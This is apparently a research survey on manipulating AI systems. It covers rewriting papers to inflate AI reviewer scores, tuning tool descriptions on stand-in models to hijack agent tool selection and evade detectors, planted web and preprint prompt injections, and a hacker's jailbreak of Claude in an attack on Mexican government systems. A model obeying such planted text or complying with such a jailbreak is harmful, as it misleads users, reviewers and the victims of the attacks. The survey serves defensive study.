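| Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any edits, including fabrication | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for more than a third of papers after cosmetic edits, but 27% also rose with no edits at all (first row), because the reviewer is so inconsistent. In a separate test with the same model and instructions, 79% of papers did not get the same score on all three identical runs. The evidence that cosmetic edits have an effect is that about nine more papers in a hundred rose with them than without, and six fewer fell. That difference is statistically significant but small.

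The control matters more for some statistics than for others. Random changes in score largely cancel in an average, so noise alone can't easily produce the average gain of 0.45 that Baumann and colleagues found over many papers. But noise inflates any count of papers whose scores rose, and it also inflates an average if a program keeps whichever version happened to score best.

Yang and colleagues do both of these things, and they didn't run unedited papers through the whole loop as a control. Their reviewers gave much steadier scores than Qwen, so re-scoring alone would probably raise few papers by a full point, but this control would make the 75.1% more convincing.

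Letting the editing model fabricate hardly helped, and the overall change in scores was not significant by the study's standard. The model almost always added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing stronger evidence.

### Why the studies disagree

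The studies allowed different edits. In the cosmetic setting of *Review Arcade*, the editor mainly clarified and reorganized text. It could make rhetorical changes, such as reframing a weakness as a deliberate choice, only in the setting that also allowed fabrication, and it rarely did so there. Yang and colleagues got the largest gains by changing how a paper presents its own importance, a kind of edit that *Review Arcade* in effect barely tested.

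They also started each round from the latest version, whether or not the last round had helped. In Yang and colleagues' loop, only about 31% of rounds produced a version good enough to keep. A program that kept every change would have built on many failed edits and could easily have lost an early gain by the tenth round.

The reviewers also differed, since Qwen3.6-35B is a small open-weight model that read text extracted from each paper, while the three commercial models read PDFs. Three reviews per round are also a better basis for choosing between drafts than one review from a model that often gives inconsistent reviews.

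The choice of papers also affects the results. After cosmetic edits, scores rose for 42% of the rejected papers in *Review Arcade* and fell for 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of the accepted ones. Yang and colleagues selected papers with middling AI scores, which left room for the scores to rise. Kaneko used only papers that AI reviewers had scored below half the maximum. Some of those papers probably scored low by chance, so their scores would tend to rise on a second reading even without edits.

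No study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes, but the results are compatible. An author who reframes the whole paper and discards failed drafts can gain about a point from a fairly consistent reviewer, while cosmetic edits to a random paper, with no selection among drafts, gain very little.

### Are the revised papers simply better?

A clearer paper may deserve a higher score, because reviewers are supposed to consider clarity and sometimes miss a contribution that is badly explained. If the loop fixes such problems, it seems unfair to call its effect manipulation.

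*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Its program repeatedly revised the text of papers to improve their scores on criteria that predicted citations, with instructions not to change the results. People who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning then compared the original and revised versions without knowing which was which. Three people read each pair, and a majority preferred the revision in 287 of 364 pairs (79%).

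That finding is only limited evidence against the charge of gaming. The participants chose the version they considered better overall, including the writing, so we don't know whether they would also have rated the science more highly. In addition, the program optimized for predicted citations, not for a particular AI reviewer's verdict.

Yang and colleagues accept that clearer writing can justify some increase in score, but argue that their AI reviewers scored better presentation as if it were better science. Their main example is a paper whose score rose from 3 to 6. The first review criticized the paper for using only two datasets. The revised paper described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated that phrase as a strength and softened the criticism. The first review had the number of datasets right, so the new wording didn't correct a misunderstanding.

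Another part of the example is less persuasive. The team says three of the six original criticisms disappeared although the revision had resolved none of them. But one of the three was that the paper lacked an analysis of computational cost, and the revision added one to the discussion. If that analysis was sound, the reviewer was right to drop the complaint.

The team's own audit also complicates the claim that the science stayed fixed. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions blind, and only 20 pairs met the study's threshold for having the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement between versions averaged 1.93 for the experimental setup but only 0.97 for the conclusions and main claims. Yang and colleagues treat conclusions as part of the narrative framing, which seems too generous, since what a paper claims to have shown is surely part of its scientific content.

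The audit is also weak evidence for the opposite view. If the experiments stayed the same and the claims changed, the higher scores may reflect bolder claims rather than clearer writing. The audit can't show which, because the annotators weren't asked which claims the evidence supported.

The relative success of different edits is stronger evidence that clarity wasn't driving the gains. The program kept only 27.8% of the rounds that included polishing the prose, slightly below the overall rate of 30.8%. It kept 49.3% of the rounds that changed the paper's comparison with earlier work. Such a change can correct an unfairly modest account or exaggerate the paper's novelty, and the AI reviewers didn't reliably distinguish the two.

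*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) rewrites papers in opposite rhetorical directions while trying to preserve their content. The framing of evidence and the strength of novelty claims had the largest effects on the overall assessment. This again suggests that the reviewers were responding to more than readability.

So the largest gains probably involve inflated assessments, even if many of the edits are improvements. A cleaner test would have human experts score the soundness and contribution of both versions separately, without knowing which came first. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran such a test. Kaneko found that AI scores started slightly below those of human ICLR reviewers and ended well above them, but the humans had reviewed only the original papers.

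Baumann and colleagues also warn that if every author writes for the same reviewer, papers may converge on one style, even if each becomes clearer. After rewriting, the abstracts and introductions in their sample became 6.5% more similar to one another, by a measure based on numerical representations of the text. Conferences can forbid the hidden instructions that some authors have planted in papers, but rewriting is difficult to ban because it looks like ordinary revision.

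As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues recommend that the AI reviewer assess the methods, experiments and results before it considers the writing, but they didn't test this. Authors could still earn credit for clarity, but a better introduction would have less influence on the assessment of the science.

### The ceiling

Better presentation can't fully compensate for missing evidence. Yang and colleagues found that scores for papers with concrete experimental gaps, such as tests on a single dataset, leveled off around 5.0 to 5.5, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. On ICLR's scale, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it, so many weak papers would improve by a point or more and still be below the threshold.

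Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected gained about as much as borderline papers but leveled off at a lower score.

New experiments may get a paper past this ceiling. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews and can run code and design experiments. Over 30 papers, the average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, counting the best revision of each. All 30 reached at least 6, up from 12 at the start. The gain of 1.16 is no larger than the gain from presentation edits alone, but these papers started at about the score where those edits stopped helping. Different reviewers scored the two systems' papers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

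A higher AI score doesn't guarantee acceptance, either. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15, and human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. An extra point from an AI reviewer helps most when the paper is borderline and the conference gives the AI's score significant weight.

### Practicing on a different reviewer

An author usually can't query the conference's AI reviewer before submitting, and may not know which model it uses. The author would then have to get the 27 reviews from a stand-in model, and the gain would help only if it transferred to the conference's reviewer.

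Yang and colleagues took papers optimized for one model and had the other models review them. The average gain was 1.42 points with the original reviewer and 0.88 with a different one, so about 60% of the gain carried over. Results varied widely between pairs of models.

| Model used for practice | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
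| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Papers tuned on Sonnet 4.5 gained more when reviewed by Sonnet 4 than by Sonnet 4.5 itself, which suggests that Sonnet 4's scores are easier to raise. Papers tuned on GPT-5-mini and reviewed by Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.13, which is close to zero.

The sample was probably tiny. Every figure in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, rounded to two decimals, as it would be with five papers and three reviews each. The gain of 2.27 is also well above the 1.47 for the same model in the main experiment, so these papers may have been unusually easy to improve.

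Changing the review instructions mattered less. With Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, papers tuned under ICLR's guidelines gained 1.20 points under those guidelines, 0.60 under NeurIPS's and 0.53 under ICML's. NeurIPS and ICML use a shorter, six-point scale, so each gain is between 11% and 13% of the available range.

Kaneko also tested, on more papers, whether the gains transfer to a different reviewing model. Average scores across the five conferences, which use different scales, rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5 when the same model guided the search and reviewed the result. When a different model reviewed it, they rose only to between 3.2 and 3.8, so between about a third and three fifths of the gain carried over, depending on the model. Keeping the reviewing model secret would therefore reduce the effect but not prevent it.

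A conference could also have another model paraphrase the abstract before review, which removed part of the gain in Kaneko's tests. Paraphrasing would presumably help less if the author has reframed the paper's whole argument, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the framing.

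## Experiments on tool selection: one edit, or practice on a stand-in model

Agents choose tools largely by reading text that the tools' makers wrote. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a maker publishes a server that offers one or more tools. The agent's software fetches a list of tools from every connected server and passes the lists to the model with the user's request. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), the model receives each tool's name, its description, the inputs it takes and the name of its server. The model doesn't receive the tool's code or any information about how well the tool has worked for others.

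When a library holds too many tools to list, a retrieval step first shortlists the ones whose descriptions best match the request, as in shopping assistants. The model reads only this shortlist.

*Ads for Agents* (2026) notes that the maker of the chosen tool may earn service fees or advertising income. A malicious maker could instead publish a working copy of a popular tool that also does something harmful, and the agent would see only the result it asked for.

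### One added sentence

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*) tested models on pairs of tools that worked identically. One tool had its original description, and the other had the same description plus a sentence claiming that the tool was the best for its purpose and deserved priority. The team ran each of 258 requests twice, once with the tools in each order.

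GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of tests and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was 7.8 to 1. Five other wordings of the same kind of claim gave ratios between 2.0 and 6.1.

Testing both orders was essential because Qwen strongly favors the tool listed first. Given two identical descriptions, it used the first tool in 76.7% of tests and never used the second. The sentence overcame this bias. If the edited tool did about as well as before when listed first, Qwen must have used it in more than half of the tests in which it was listed second.

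Claiming that someone actively maintains the tool gave a ratio of 4.3 to 1 on GPT-4.1 but only 1.8 to 1 on Qwen. Mentioning famous companies or large numbers of users helped somewhat on GPT-4.1 and hardly at all on Qwen. A more professional or casual tone made little difference on either model. Combining the most effective edits raised the ratio to 12 to 1 on GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 on Qwen.

Across ten models, the tool with the promotional sentence was used in 81.8% of tests on average, and the original in 7.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, used the edited tool in 87.2% of tests and the original in none. The lead was narrower on ToolACE-2-8B, a small model built for tool use, at 65.1% to 18.9%. As with product listings, much of the advantage depends on competitors not making edits of their own. Against a rival with the combined edits, the tool with only the promotional sentence was used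 about as often, at 36.8% to the rival's 38.3%.

A tool maker who copies a sentence like this doesn't need to call the target model. Comparing the six wordings took about 3,100 calls per model, but only one person has to do that, as with a published jailbreak.

### What a search adds

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retested a slightly longer promotional text in a more realistic setting, with five real competing tools for each task. Without edits, each tool got about 20% of the selections. Adding the text raised the edited tool's share to between 38% on Llama 3.1 and 89% on Grok 3 Mini. Neither study included a model released in 2026.

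The team also built a search that rewrites the tool's name and description. In each round, a helper model is given the number of times the agent chose the tool in 100 requests and proposes a new version. Ten rounds take 1,000 calls to the target model. The table gives averages over the six models, with and without a defense in which a model first paraphrases every description in neutral language.

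| Text | Selected, no defense | Selected after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed promotional text | 65% | 27% |
| Search, ten rounds | 56% | 39% |
| Search that practiced against the paraphraser | not tested | 49% |

Without a defense, the fixed text did better than the search on five of the six models, even though the search had a slight advantage because its score was the best of ten rounds. Searching was worthwhile only when the paraphraser was removing obvious praise, because the helper was told to write claims that would survive rewording.

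Most of the search's gain came with the first revision, after 200 calls or fewer. The maker may not have to make those calls, because Sneh and colleagues assume that the platform tells makers how often agents choose their tools, so ordinary users' requests supply the feedback. With only these usage figures, the search still reached about 60% on DeepSeek, compared with about 80% when the helper could also see the competing tools and some requests.

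Evidence from honest editing also suggests that a few steps are enough. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) worked on a Microsoft group-chat agent that sends each request to one or more of nine skills, such as web search or calendar scheduling. They wanted each skill to receive the right requests and no others. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of selections that were correct with the share of suitable requests that the skill received, so a description that attracted every request would have scored badly.

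Hand-tuned descriptions scored 79.4%. Descriptions rewritten once by a language model that had seen the routing errors scored 79.2%, and up to ten rounds of rewriting gave the same score. Tuning one description by hand took 120 minutes, while the automated process took 3.8 minutes.

This agent had little room to improve, because descriptions generated from a skill's name alone already scored 78.4%. The team's second, more informative test used ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools, many with very poor descriptions. One rewrite gained 4.45 points, up to ten rounds gained 4.65 and up to thirty gained 5.07.

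But a single rewrite took roughly 40 routing decisions, and ten rounds took up to 400, because Zhou and colleagues first ran about 40 labeled requests for each tool to find the errors. Knowing the errors, or at least something about what the agent prefers, seems to matter. When Chen, Gao and colleagues simply had ChatGPT rewrite a tool's description in *SEEM* (2025), three models used the tool about as often as before.

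Honest improvements can also have large effects. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), models chose among five servers that did the same job. The one whose description met the documentation standard got 72% of the selections instead of the expected 20%. A sudden rise in a tool's usage is therefore poor evidence of manipulation.

### Practicing on a stand-in

The searches above need feedback from the agent that the maker wants to influence. The maker can avoid this by privately running a stand-in model. The maker invents some likely requests and competing tools, revises the tool's description until the stand-in reliably chooses that tool, and only then publishes the description.

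Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, tested this with a method called ToolHijacker. They assumed the attacker couldn't query the target model or its retrieval program, or see the tool library. For each planted tool, they used five practice requests, with Llama 3.3 70B as the stand-in. The settings allow at most 3,750 calls to the stand-in per description, and the search stops early if the stand-in chooses the tool for all five requests.

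In a library of 199 tools, Llama 3.3 70B itself chose the planted tool 99.7% of the time, and seven other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 93.4%. In a library of 9,650 tools, the figures were 89.0% and 83.4%. The team planted only seven tools in each library and tested each tool with 100 phrasings of a single task, so the results are better evidence that the method works across different phrasings than that it works for every kind of tool.

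In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) used the same stand-in but looked for descriptions that would also seem innocent. Each planted tool imitates a particular genuine one. Their search tests up to ten candidates per round for at most 300 rounds, or 3,000 stand-in calls. It took an average of 273 seconds per description on Nvidia H200 chips. If it used four chips rented at $4 an hour each, one description would cost about $1.20.

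They compared their method with ToolHijacker and several others on two benchmarks, with ten tools in each list. The table averages the two benchmarks.

| Model choosing the tool | ToolHijacker | Dai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (the stand-in itself) | 79% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 79% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 91% |

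On the four models not used for practice, the new method averaged 81.9%. Each list held one genuine tool for the task and one imitation, so the baseline is an agent that picks between them at random, which would choose the imitation a little under half the time. Two of the older methods averaged 39% and 48% on the same models, which suggests that they added almost nothing to a plain copy of the original description.

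A harder test offered three genuine tools and a planted one. The planted tool got 76% of the selections, compared with at most 25% expected by chance.

Someone who practices on a stand-in model can publish a tool description without ever calling the target model. The whole search happens on another machine, so the target's operator sees no failed attempts or gradual improvement, and a rate limit on the target has no effect. The first visible trace is the finished description in a public registry, so the rules of registries and marketplaces matter more here than the model provider's limits.

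Without querying the real agent, the tool's maker can't tell whether the text works on it until usage figures or fees start to arrive. The attack also does nothing unless someone installs the tool, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

### How far transfer holds

In both stand-in studies, the success rate was about six percentage points lower on unfamiliar models than on the stand-in. With Dai and colleagues' method, roughly four fifths of the gain over chance carried over to unfamiliar models, compared with about 60% between AI reviewers.

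These averages include some large drops. Dai and colleagues found that ToolHijacker's success on one benchmark fell from 75% on the stand-in to 43% on Qwen2.5-Coder. *ToolFlood* (2026) also warns that a mismatch between the stand-in and the target can lower success.

Choosing a stand-in from the target's own family doesn't guarantee that the text will work on the target. Shi and colleagues tested a second version of ToolHijacker that uses the stand-in's weights. In a test with one task, text tuned on Llama 2 7B succeeded 34% of the time on Llama 3 70B but 87% of the time on GPT-4o. Sneh and colleagues found that the target mattered more than the model that wrote the text. DeepSeek chose the edited tool about 60% of the time whichever model had written the description, while Gemini and Llama mostly chose it between 20% and 40% of the time (chance is 20%).

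The kind of edit seems to matter too. The method of Chen and colleagues swaps individual words and then alters individual characters, guided by queries to a model. Text tuned on either of two small models lowered GPT-3.5's use of the tool from 37% to 32% or 33%. Even searching directly against GPT-4o raised its use of the tool only from 22% to 30%. Small distortions probably exploit quirks of one model, so they carry over to other models less well than persuasive prose does, as with product listings.

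The newest target in these experiments, Qwen3.8 27B, was the most resistant to Dai and colleagues' method, but it still chose the planted tool three times in four. Results from one mid-sized open model are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would behave.

### Retrieval and longer lists

When Shi and colleagues planted handwritten commands to choose a tool in its description, GPT-4o chose it between 0.4% and 32% of the time, largely because such text doesn't resemble any request, so the retrieval step rarely shortlists the tool. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that similarity between the request and the description was the strongest predictor of which tool a model selects, so a description that matches likely requests makes a tool more likely to be both shortlisted and chosen.

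ToolHijacker's tool descriptions have two parts: text that matches requests, to get the tool onto the shortlist, and text that argues for choosing it. With only the first part, one planted tool always reached the shortlist, but the agent chose it just 5% of the time. With only the second, it reached the shortlist 65% of the time and the agent chose it 63% of the time. With both, the agent chose it 99% of the time. Even in the library of 9,650 tools, tools with the full descriptions reached a shortlist of five in 95% of cases.

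Other work suggests that this success depends on preparing for retrieval. Zhou and colleagues tuned descriptions on short fixed lists and then tested them with retrieval from the full collection. F1 rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 for descriptions tuned with retrieval in place. (The second group left out tools with no retrieval errors to fix, which flatters it.)

A poor guess about the retrieval program can make a tool less likely to be retrieved. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, text tuned on a keyword-matching program cut how often a tool appeared in an OpenAI retrieval model's top five from 82% to 49%. But text tuned on the OpenAI model raised the rate for the keyword program from 57% to 92%.

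Longer tool lists reduce the attack's success only a little. When Dai and colleagues doubled the list from ten tools to twenty, success on the stand-in model fell from 88% to 80%. Part of that drop comes from the model choosing tools less accurately in general, since its accuracy without any attack also fell, from 82% to 76%. On models the attack hadn't been practiced on, success fell only from 81.9% to 80.4%.

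### Defenses

Paraphrasing was the most useful defense in these studies, but its effect shrank when the attacker practiced against it, as the earlier table shows. The version that Sneh and colleagues tested also rewrites only tool descriptions, and names alone can influence the choice. When two tools were identical except that their names ended in 1 and 2, Qwen2.5-7B chose the "1" tool 73% of the time, averaged over both orders.

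Shi and colleagues tried two models trained to ignore instructions in outside text. The version of ToolHijacker that doesn't use the stand-in's weights still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Such training is limited here because an agent needs tool descriptions to choose among tools. Filters that look for unnatural text missed most of the planted descriptions, although with seven per library, each miss or catch changes the rate by 14 percentage points.

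In tests by Dai and colleagues, a language model instructed to look for malicious descriptions caught 85% of ToolHijacker's descriptions on one benchmark and 79% on the other, because they contained blunt orders to choose the tool. It caught none of the descriptions from the newer method, and four other detectors caught at most 6% of them. Another detector, made for prompt injection in general, flagged every honest description.

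People also had trouble spotting the newer method's texts. When twenty participants ranked sets of six descriptions from most to least suspicious, these texts got an average rank of 4.00, compared with 4.03 for the honest originals. Some agents show users a tool's description and ask for approval before running the tool, but this check is unlikely to help if the description looks normal. A stricter filter would probably also flag many honest makers' descriptions, because the innocent-looking texts mostly contain mild praise that honest makers write too.

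Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because nothing ties a tool's description to what the tool does. They propose giving agents a separate record of how each tool has behaved for others, kept by a trusted third party or a decentralized system. This resembles the published performance records that Tang and colleagues favor for tool markets. Such a record would have to measure whether the tool did its job rather than how often agents chose it, since a manipulated description inflates that count.

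## What has been observed in live systems

Cases of people steering live AI models come to light when somebody scans public pages for planted text, finds an attacker's logs by chance, or monitors the accounts using a model they run. This evidence can establish that steering happens, and often who does it and what they want. It almost never gives a success rate, because nobody outside an experiment counts the attempts that failed or went unnoticed.

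The effort behind planted text is especially hard to judge because the public sees only the final draft. That draft looks the same whether its author wrote it in a minute or revised it fifty times, testing it on a private copy of the model.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct texts designed to make AI assistants favor a particular company. The texts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses rather than scammers, and one sold security products.

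The texts are embedded in buttons that offer to summarize a web page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in, which asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep such facts between conversations, so a successful instruction could affect a recommendation weeks later. The assistant receives the company's words as if the user had typed them, unlike a planted product listing, so the results from simulated shops don't carry over directly.

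Microsoft's account gives no indication that the companies revised their texts after seeing results. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including website plugins, that supply the button and the wording ready-made, so a company can use one without querying the target model.

Microsoft didn't measure how often the texts worked. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. The companies may not know either, because AI brand recommendations vary across nearly every query, according to a report by the research firm SparkToro cited in Search Engine Journal. A company that checks once or twice could easily credit the plugin for a recommendation it would have received anyway.

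### Instructions planted on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions, and added matches from two search engines for internet-connected machines. About half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. The rest were 15,387 genuine instructions to AI systems, on 11,722 pages.

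Only 1,521 of these texts, from 139 sites, were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Most of the rest were meant to disrupt, block or identify automated visitors. Among the reputation texts, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 502 contained a demand for a positive review, and 542 contained a demand that the model cite the page. Almost all of those 542 came from a single site, so the number of sites is a better guide to how common the practice is.

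The planted instructions show few signs of tuning. Just 54 templates account for 95% of those found. The team found year-old copies of some affected pages, and 66% of these copies already contained a planted instruction. People seem to copy a text and leave it alone, but the team checked the old copies only for the presence of an instruction, so it would have missed changes in wording.

Khodayari and colleagues also measured whether the texts work, which field studies rarely do. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each containing a different planted text and supplied in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Models followed the instruction most often when they received the page as plain text, probably because stripping out the page's code also removes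 the signs that somebody had hidden the instruction.

These rates cover pranks and copyright notices as well as promotion, and the task was to summarize a page rather than recommend a product. They are still consistent with the tool experiments, in which handwritten commands to choose a tool usually failed.

A larger limitation is that the scan searched for command phrases, so it could find only text that sounds like a command. The most effective texts in the simulated shops were arguments and customer reviews, and the scan would miss a seller who had tuned a listing with a method like CORE. The texts it found were crude and fixed partly because of how the team searched.

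In April 2026 Google reported its own scan of the same kind of archive, also starting from known phrases. It found several sites with text instructing assistants to promote a business over its rivals, including one elaborate text that an automated marketing tool had apparently generated. Marketing firms may have begun to tune such texts for their clients, though the tool could have generated this one without testing it. Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers data theft and sabotage, not promotion.

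### One false article

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, planted a falsehood online without including any instruction to the model. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website, claiming to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews in Google's search results and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

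Germain's test needed only one text and no revision, but the target was unusually easy. Presumably nobody else had published a ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists, so the assistants had no competing page to consider. A headphone seller faces thousands of rival pages, and the laboratory experiments measured gains in rank on lists that always included competitors. The test is good evidence that one page can fill a gap on the web, but only weak evidence about whether a page can overtake a rival.

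It also gives a rough estimate of how fast a seller could run trial and error on the live web. If a search engine takes up to a day to pick up each new draft, the seller could test about 30 a month.

The answers changed after the story came out. When Gizmodo checked, Google's answer was that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT's answers apparently no longer included the claim either. Google's answer also mentioned a recent "study" of fabricated blog posts that had fooled AI systems, so the press coverage may have corrected the answer. If so, the next false article on an obscure subject would work just as well.

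### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports 17 such preprints, with instructions in white text that asked for only positive reviews. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025) reports that the authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counts 18 papers. One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while others defended the practice as a countermeasure against reviewers who rely on AI.

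Nobody has shown that any of these instructions changed a real review. According to the journal Nature, as cited in Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*, it remains unclear how often AI reviewers act on them. In a small test by Lin, hidden instructions had no effect when the person using the model explicitly asked for criticism. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes other experiments that found higher ratings and fewer reported weaknesses across several review systems. The result probably depends a good deal on what the reviewer asks the model to do.

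The hidden instructions found in real papers look like first drafts. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) compared a fixed hidden instruction with one that a helper model revised repeatedly after reading a stand-in reviewer's reviews, and the revised version raised scores more reliably. Most of the wording quoted from real papers is closer to the fixed version, though a few authors planted detailed evaluation frameworks that could have taken some testing.

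*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a shift from hidden instructions to ordinary-looking changes in presentation. All its evidence for the second stage comes from experiments, including those by Yang, Kaneko, Baumann and their colleagues. Authors may well be making such changes to real submissions, but only their drafts and account histories would show it.

### How conferences responded

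The machine-learning conference ICML ruled in 2025 that hiding an instruction in a submitted paper to obtain a favorable AI review is scientific misconduct. According to its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the rule applies even though reviewers were forbidden to use AI, just as an author may not bribe a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. ICML allows hidden text meant to detect AI use.

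The organizers of ICML 2026 then used such text themselves, hiding an instruction in every submitted paper that told any AI reading it to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person also checked every suspicious review.

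ICML caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. It rejected 497 papers because the reviewer their authors had designated was among those caught.

This is much better evidence that live AI reviewers follow hidden text than what is known about the dishonest authors' attempts. The organizers used a fixed instruction and got hundreds of confirmed successes from models they didn't control. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models had obeyed more than 80% of the time. The field count of 795 can't confirm that rate, because Agarwal and colleagues don't know how many reviewers used AI and then removed the phrases or rewrote the text. The count is a minimum, since the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

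But a request to include two harmless phrases doesn't conflict with anything the reviewer wants, so a model could easily follow it and still ignore an instruction to raise the score.

NeurIPS, another large conference, also hid prompts in submissions in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, found the hidden text and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He reconsidered after finding the same thing in a second paper. Since organizers now plant text too, a hidden instruction in a submission doesn't prove that the author cheated.

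### Tool listings

Field evidence is scarcest for tool selection. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), the closest large survey, searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for text that pages don't display but AI agents receive. It did not cover the registries where agents find tools.

A project's README file, which introduces it to visitors, is the closest thing on GitHub to a tool listing. The project's owners write it, and a visitor's coding agent may read it before using the software. Among the two million most popular projects, 107 had hidden text for AI agents in their READMEs, and only 4 of those texts were attacks. However, the risk to their reputation deters owners of popular projects from attacking their users far more than it deters someone who has just published an unknown tool.

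Nakibly and Babo also searched nearly 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, all of which anybody can post. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that project maintainers use to sort reports or check code. In one, an ordinary-looking bug report contained a hidden request for the maintainers' agent to leak an access token.

About one attack in five named the targeted agent's real tools or output fields, so its author must have read the project's published setup. Reading the setup requires no calls to the target, and an attacker who has it could also practice on a private copy of the agent. The weight-based attacks on simulated shops were made without knowledge of the deployed prompt, but projects on GitHub sometimes publish theirs.

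The team replayed the 43 attacks against five models in the role of the targeted agent. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments stopped all the attacks, and this is a much simpler defense than any needed in the tool-selection experiments.

That contrast arises because the survey counted hidden attacks. A maker who wants an agent to pick a tool doesn't need to hide anything, since one visible sentence of praise was enough in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. The GitHub figures therefore don't measure how many tool makers tune their descriptions, and a low count of hidden attacks doesn't suggest that few do.

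### Jailbreaks in real attacks

The clearest record of trial and error on a deployed model is a set of conversations between Claude and a hacker who began attacking Mexican government systems in December 2025. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, came across the conversations in publicly accessible data.

According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the hacker claimed to be working for a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Claude resisted when the hacker added rules about deleting logs, and explained that a legitimate tester has no reason to hide. This explanation gave the hacker much more information than a flat refusal would have. The hacker then stopped the back-and-forth and supplied a detailed playbook, which got past the safeguards.

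Hackread, a cybersecurity news site, adds figures from Gambit's full report. The hacker sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and the AI ran 5,317 commands in response. One message contained a 1,084-line manual that still included an instruction to delete history files. If this manual was the playbook, Claude accepted an instruction in a long document that it had refused in conversation.

We don't know how many attempts the jailbreak took. The 1,088 prompts cover the whole operation, much of which presumably came after the safeguards had failed, so that number is at best an upper limit. Anthropic said only that the hacker kept probing until Claude complied. Even then, Claude sometimes refused, and the hacker rephrased the request. This matches laboratory findings that a reusable jailbreak works on most requests but not all.

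Parts of the story are disputed. OpenAI says its models refused the hacker's attempts to misuse them, while Gambit attributes 2,597 reports on the victims' systems to one of those models. Mexico's electoral institute says it found no breach. Gambit also published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, so the central claim seems sound.

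The case is also unrepresentative, because it came to light through the hacker's carelessness. Someone who tried the same thing and gave up after twenty refusals would have left nothing for Gambit to find.

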